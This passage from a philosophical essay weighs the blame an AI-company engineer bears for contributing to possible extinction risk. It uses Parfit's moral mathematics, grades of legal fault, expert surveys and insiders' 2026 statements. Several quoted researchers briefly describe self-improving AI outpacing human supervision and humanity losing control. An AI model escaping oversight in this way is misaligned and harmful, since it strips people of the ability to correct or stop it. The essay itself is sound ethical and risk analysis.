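Even a well-informed decision might not be enough to justify obedience when the stakes are this high. Whatever the general case for obedience, Estlund thinks nobody should accept that a soldier must obey if doing so would contribute to "the imminent collapse of civilization". Renzo replies that an order might also be necessary to prevent that collapse, and that a state couldn't prevent it if people disobeyed whenever they suspected a catastrophe. This is a serious point about armies, but it would justify the engineer's deference only if the public had decided that her company's model was needed to avert a disaster. At present, that claim comes mostly from the companies.

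The engineer might defer properly and the disaster might still happen. Renzo thinks a soldier who was right to obey a mistaken order should still regret what he did, and perhaps apologise to his victims, though he was not at fault. The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks the soldier's position is tragic, because he does wrong whether he fights or refuses. Renzo's account seems to fit the engineer better, since she could resign without wronging her fellow citizens.

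### When the insider is wrong

The best argument for deference is that a person can know more than lawmakers and still have worse judgement. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The people who knew the model best had probably overestimated the immediate danger.

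The engineer could be making a similar mistake. If she works among people who talk about catastrophe every day, she may take their agreement for independent evidence. She may understand training runs well but know little about how governments and hospitals would respond if something went wrong. A legislator who has listened to both sceptics and alarmed insiders might reach a more balanced view without knowing how to train a model.

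Renzo takes this worry seriously. Under his rule, a soldier should obey a legitimate state acting in good faith unless he is justified in believing that it has made a mistake and is sufficiently confident that it has. He must look harder at an order when a mistake is more likely or would do more harm, but if he remains unsure, he should obey. McMahan recommends the reverse. In a passage that Estlund quotes, he says that a soldier who is uncertain about a war should presume that not fighting is the morally safer course.

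Renzo's default makes sense when refusing could also be disastrous, for example if soldiers stayed at home during a real invasion. The engineer's refusal is seldom that dangerous, because the company will usually replace her and at worst will finish the model later. She therefore needs less confidence to resign than a soldier needs to disobey. If she were thinking of sabotaging the training run, she should give much more weight to her doubts about her own judgement.

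Doubt may also change her estimate less than she expects. She needs to be confident only that people shouldn't run this risk of a catastrophe, not that one will happen. Suppose she sees an 80 per cent chance that the optimists are right and the danger is zero, and a 20 per cent chance that the true figure is the 10 per cent she started with. The overall risk is then 2 per cent, which is much lower but still a frightening chance of everyone dying.

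Insiders can also underestimate the danger. They earn their living from the work, and people who found the danger intolerable may have left or never applied, so the calm of those who remain is weak evidence that the work is safe. If the engineer distrusts her judgement, she could ask the company to show its test results to outside experts who own no shares in it, and see whether they reach a different figure.

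## Is foreseeing a possible catastrophe enough for blame?

The engineer's 10 per cent figure is hypothetical, but in September 2026 several employees of AI companies said publicly what they foresee. Whether such foresight makes an employee blameworthy depends on exactly what she believes and how much of the danger comes from her own work.

### What Coxon, Hubinger and Marks said

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote, in his best-known sentence, that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*). In that sentence he was reporting what his colleagues believe,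 and he gave no probability.

His later statements are more exact. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that there is no risk of extinction yet, because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. He fears a system that improves itself faster than anyone can supervise it. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that on 5 October he told the New York City Council that humanity would probably lose control of these systems on the industry's current path, and that extinction could follow.

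Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. His own estimate is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He thinks the risk from present models is low, but he is worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning such a system and is not clearly on track to get one.

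Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). In a post reprinted in *Are We Cooked?* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. He gave no figure for the likelihood. He said senior employees are generally the most concerned. He thinks companies continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise build the technology first. He does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make these outcomes less likely.

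Other insiders have gone further. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, called that absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative.

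Hubinger's figure covers everything the industry may do in ten years. It doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from any one company, let alone one person.

### What other experts expect

The research group AI Impacts regularly surveys people who publish at the leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. In its latest survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The answers therefore include outcomes in which people survive but have no say in their future. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and employees of frontier AI companies are probably under-represented because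 their employers publish less than they used to.

The respondents also disagreed widely. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of the 2023 answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent, but thinks their answers probably reflected published polls and other training data. A figure repeated this often can come to look better supported than it is.

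The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly. By 2100 the figures rise to 2 and 10 per cent. Hubinger is much more pessimistic than this panel, since he gives a higher probability to a worse event in less time.

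Some people reject the danger of human extinction. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing everyone, as The Next Web reports. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the arguments "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) and thinks companies like them because they attract a certain kind of recruit. Coxon himself has admitted that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) adds that a dangerous capability leads to catastrophe only if somebody deploys the system and it then defeats the safeguards and kills everyone. Each of those steps needs its own argument.

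The sceptics may be right, but their doubts can excuse the engineer only if she shares them. Similarly, a driver who thinks the ice on a lake will probably crack can't defend driving onto it by saying that a friend thought it would hold.

### Grades of fault

Criminal lawyers rank the states of mind in which people do harm, and the ranking also helps in judging moral blame. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 draft that many American states have borrowed from, uses four grades.

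| Grade | State of mind | When the engineer would fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | She aims at the harm | If she wanted people to die |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain that her act will cause it | If she thought extinction would almost certainly follow from her work |
| Recklessness | She is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway | If she saw the danger and added to it without a good enough reason |
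| Negligence | She is unaware of a risk that she should have noticed | If she had missed a danger that a reasonable engineer would have seen |

The engineer knows about the danger, but she doesn't want anyone to die and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. If she is at fault, it is for recklessness. But foreseeing a risk doesn't by itself make someone reckless. A surgeon may foresee a 30 per cent chance that a dying child will not survive an operation, and nobody blames her for operating if the child has no better chance. The engineer is reckless only if the risk is substantial, unjustified and attributable to her.

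No fixed percentage makes a risk substantial, because that also depends on what could go wrong. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. The danger the engineer foresees is ten times as likely and would kill everyone else as well, so it is substantial by any reasonable standard.

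Whether it is justified is a harder question. A passenger with a dying child in his arms might agree to the jump if it was the only way to reach the hospital in time. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He has put his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

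The engineer's 10 per cent is far too high by Aaronson's standard. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But a person can want the whole industry to slow down without thinking everyone who still works in it is reckless. Marks, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", is an example.

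Blame also depends on whether the engineer herself thinks the risk is justified. Suppose she has concluded, after a lot of thought, that a 10 per cent risk is worth taking because the likely alternative is worse. If she is mistaken, she has done wrong in good faith and deserves less blame. An engineer who thinks the risk is indefensible but stays for the salary is reckless by her own standards, whatever the correct Faust parameter is.

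### The colleague who never asked

An employee who has said "I think this could kill everyone" can't plead ignorance later. A colleague who has never thought about the subject seems to be in a better position, but Jaspers held that people who conveniently close their eyes are guilty too, and the law is similar.

In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man named Jewell, who had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He knew about the compartment but said he didn't know what was in it. The judges held that someone who deliberately avoids finding out can count as knowing. An engineer who skips every talk on catastrophic risk because he suspects he would have to resign afterwards is in Jewell's position, and is at least as much to blame as a colleague who listened.

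A person can also be ignorant without having avoided learning the truth. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He didn't know the treatment was dangerous, but he would have if he had read his medical journals. Smith asks whether he is to blame for the injury or only for neglecting his reading. Either way, he is to blame for something. How much an employee ought to have read depends on what warnings he had, and by late 2026 AI company staff had many. According to ABC11's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

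If a colleague has studied the evidence carefully, agrees with Marcus and turns out to be wrong, he has made a mistake, perhaps a terrible one, but he was not reckless. We can fairly judge him less harshly than the engineer, because he did what anyone could reasonably ask of him before he went to work.

That still leaves the engineer more to blame than an incurious colleague, and some of this difference is fair. A driver who sees a child in the road and doesn't brake has done something worse than a driver who didn't see the child because he was daydreaming.

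But it would be a mistake to blame an employee for saying what she believes. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presents Hubinger's estimate as a threat. Yet if Hubinger had kept the number to himself, the danger would have been just as great and the public would have known less about it. Punishing employees for this kind of candour will discourage it. An employee's belief bears on whether she should be doing the work, but telling people about it counts in her favour, even if it also deprives her of an excuse.

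### A worked example

Whether the risk is hers depends partly on arithmetic. In this example, whose numbers are illustrative and describe no real company, an AI company with 5,000 employees adds 1 percentage point to the chance of human extinction in a world of 8.3 billion people. Expected deaths are the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they do.

- For the whole company, that is 0.01 × 8.3 billion, or 83 million expected deaths.
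- An equal share for one employee is 0.01 ÷ 5,000, which is a risk of 2 in a million, or about 16,600 expected deaths.
- If a replacement would do 90 per cent of the same work, the employee makes a difference of only a tenth of that, or about 1,660 expected deaths.
- If her work lowers the risk by the same amount, the sign reverses and she saves about 1,660 lives in expectation.

Marks and Nanda hope or believe that the last line describes them. The engineer, who restarts training runs, can say the same only if the company as a whole makes the world safer, as Carlsmith argues about Anthropic.

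The first three figures are enormous compared with the harm most people do in their jobs. Even if the company adds only a hundredth of a percentage point, an equal share is still 166 expected deaths. But the risk that the employee's share poses to any one person is tiny. A risk of 2 in a million is roughly what an American runs on the roads in six days.

### Parfit on moral mathematics

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people make systematic mistakes in calculations like these. One of the five he lists in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is dividing a joint effect equally among the people who produce it.

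He imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them by standing together on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and if you go elsewhere you can save ten other people on your own. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the lives saved, you would save 25 people by joining and only ten by leaving, so you should join. But if you join, the ten die, and the miners would have been rescued without you.

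Dividing the expected deaths equally among employees fails at an AI company for the same reason. It assigns 16,600 deaths to the canteen cook, although the models would be just as dangerous without the cook's work. For a researcher whose idea makes the next model possible, the same figure is probably far too low.

The figure for a replaceable employee looks more sensible, but it oddly leaves nearly 75 million expected deaths attributed to nobody, because each employee can point to the person who would have replaced her. If each of the 5,000 employees makes a difference of 1,660 expected deaths, together they account for 8.3 million of the 83 million that the company's work causes.

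Parfit answers this too, with a case in which two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Both plainly acted wrongly, even though neither made a difference to whether he died. Parfit says an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. He defines the set as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That excludes the cook but may well include the engineer, if a few hundred people like her could stop the training by leaving together and nobody elsewhere would complete it.

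He also rejects the idea that a harm is too small to matter if each victim can barely notice it. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse, and together they cause agony. So the engineer can't dismiss her 2 in a million just because nobody would worry about it.

Nor can she dismiss it because the chance is small. Parfit grants that a person may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody. But if nuclear reactor designers ignored every daily chance of that size, across many components and reactors, they would soon cause a disaster.

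### Expected deaths and blame

Even a correct count of expected deaths would not measure blame. An official who approves a vaccine for a hundred million people may expect fifty of them to die from a rare reaction, but she deserves thanks if the disease would have killed half a million. A man who sticks pins in a doll because he believes it will kill his sister has done something vile, even though the expected number of deaths is zero.

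Two engineers who do identical jobs at the same AI company, and so add equally to the expected number of deaths, can deserve very different amounts of blame. Suppose one spent months studying whether the company reduces the risk of catastrophe and mistakenly concluded that it does. The other believes the company increases the risk but works there to pay off her mortgage.

The figure of 16,600 deaths is also an average across possible futures, so it doesn't show how the risk is distributed. In almost all of those futures the work of the employee in the example contributes to no deaths, and in a very few it contributes to everyone's. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and he thinks this deserves very serious weight. But he won't call such a risk forbidden based on that calculation alone, because philosophers still disagree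 about how to weigh tiny chances of vast harm. His caution does little to excuse the engineer, because her estimate of the overall danger is 100,000 times higher than one in a million.

### The atmosphere at Trinity

Scientists have worried before that their work might end the world. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Three physicists later examined the problem in detail and agreed, but they ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". Häggström quotes this as a sign that the Manhattan Project went ahead without certainty that the atmosphere would not burn. But the report is dated 1946, after the Trinity test of July 1945, so it is an imperfect guide to what the physicists believed at the time of the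 test.

Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly set a limit in advance. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit would mean roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

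There are good reasons to doubt the figure. It comes from a magazine article written 14 years after the test. In his 1956 memoir, Compton set a stricter condition, that the bombs must never be made without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. The 1946 report doesn't calculate a probability either, but compares how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. When the story resurfaced in the 1970s, Bethe answered that ignition had never been a matter of probabilities because it was impossible.

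If Compton did set the limit, he set it for the whole project, so the relevant comparison is with her company's one percentage point of risk, which is more than 3,000 times the limit. The engineer's equal share, 2 in a million, would fall below the limit, but so would the share of anyone who worked at Los Alamos, whatever the overall danger.

The physicists also understood how the air would have to burn, so they could calculate whether it would, and other physicists could check Bethe's reasons for confidence. The engineer has no such calculation for superintelligence. Neither does Hubinger, who says nobody at his company has a plan yet.

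On the eve of the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and if so whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. A technician might have overheard him, come to believe there was a 10 per cent chance that everyone would die, and gone back to wiring the detonators. He would seem blameworthy for being willing to put the world at risk, even though he would not have done so, because the air could not have burned.

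### If nothing happens

Most people's reactions to recklessness depend on how things turn out. If the man with the failing brakes gets to work safely, his neighbours may call him an idiot. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, they will hold him responsible for her death. Yet he did the same thing in both cases and had no control over where the child was. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed a driver like this in *Moral Luck* (1979). He thought the problem had no easy solution, because people believe that luck shouldn't affect blame but still blame the unlucky driver more.

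Michael Zimmerman, another philosopher, argues that the unlucky driver is responsible for more, since he is responsible for a death, but is no more to blame, because he was no more careless than the driver who killed no one. On this view, if the engineer is reckless, she is equally to blame whether or not her model kills millions.

Extinction gives this view extra support, because nobody would be left to blame anyone afterwards. Moral blame, like McKinnon's proposed crime of postericide, therefore has to apply before the harm occurs.

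Bernard Williams, whose paper on moral luck prompted Nagel's, thought that success could sometimes justify a gamble after the fact. His example is a painter like Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. Williams suggests that whether he was right to go may depend on whether he becomes a great painter, which he can't know when he leaves. The engineer might hope that success will justify her work in a similar way. If AI cures most diseases by 2040, people may look back on her as one of those who made it possible.

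But Williams didn't think Gauguin's success would give his family any less reason to complain, and the people the engineer endangers are in a worse position than a deserted family. A trustee who bets a widow's pension on a horse has wronged her even if the horse wins and he gives her the money.

Survival wouldn't prove that the engineer had overestimated the danger either. Someone might start out thinking the true risk was equally likely to be 10 per cent or zero. If the period of danger passes and nobody has died, she should lower her probability that the risk was 10 per cent only from 50 per cent to about 47, because a catastrophe with a 10 per cent chance usually doesn't happen. But most people will probably take their survival as proof that the worriers were foolish.

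An employee who resigns is still subject to luck. Coxon said he left because he "can't be part of this anymore", but OpenAI and Anthropic can keep building on three years of his research, and he no longer has any say in how they use it.
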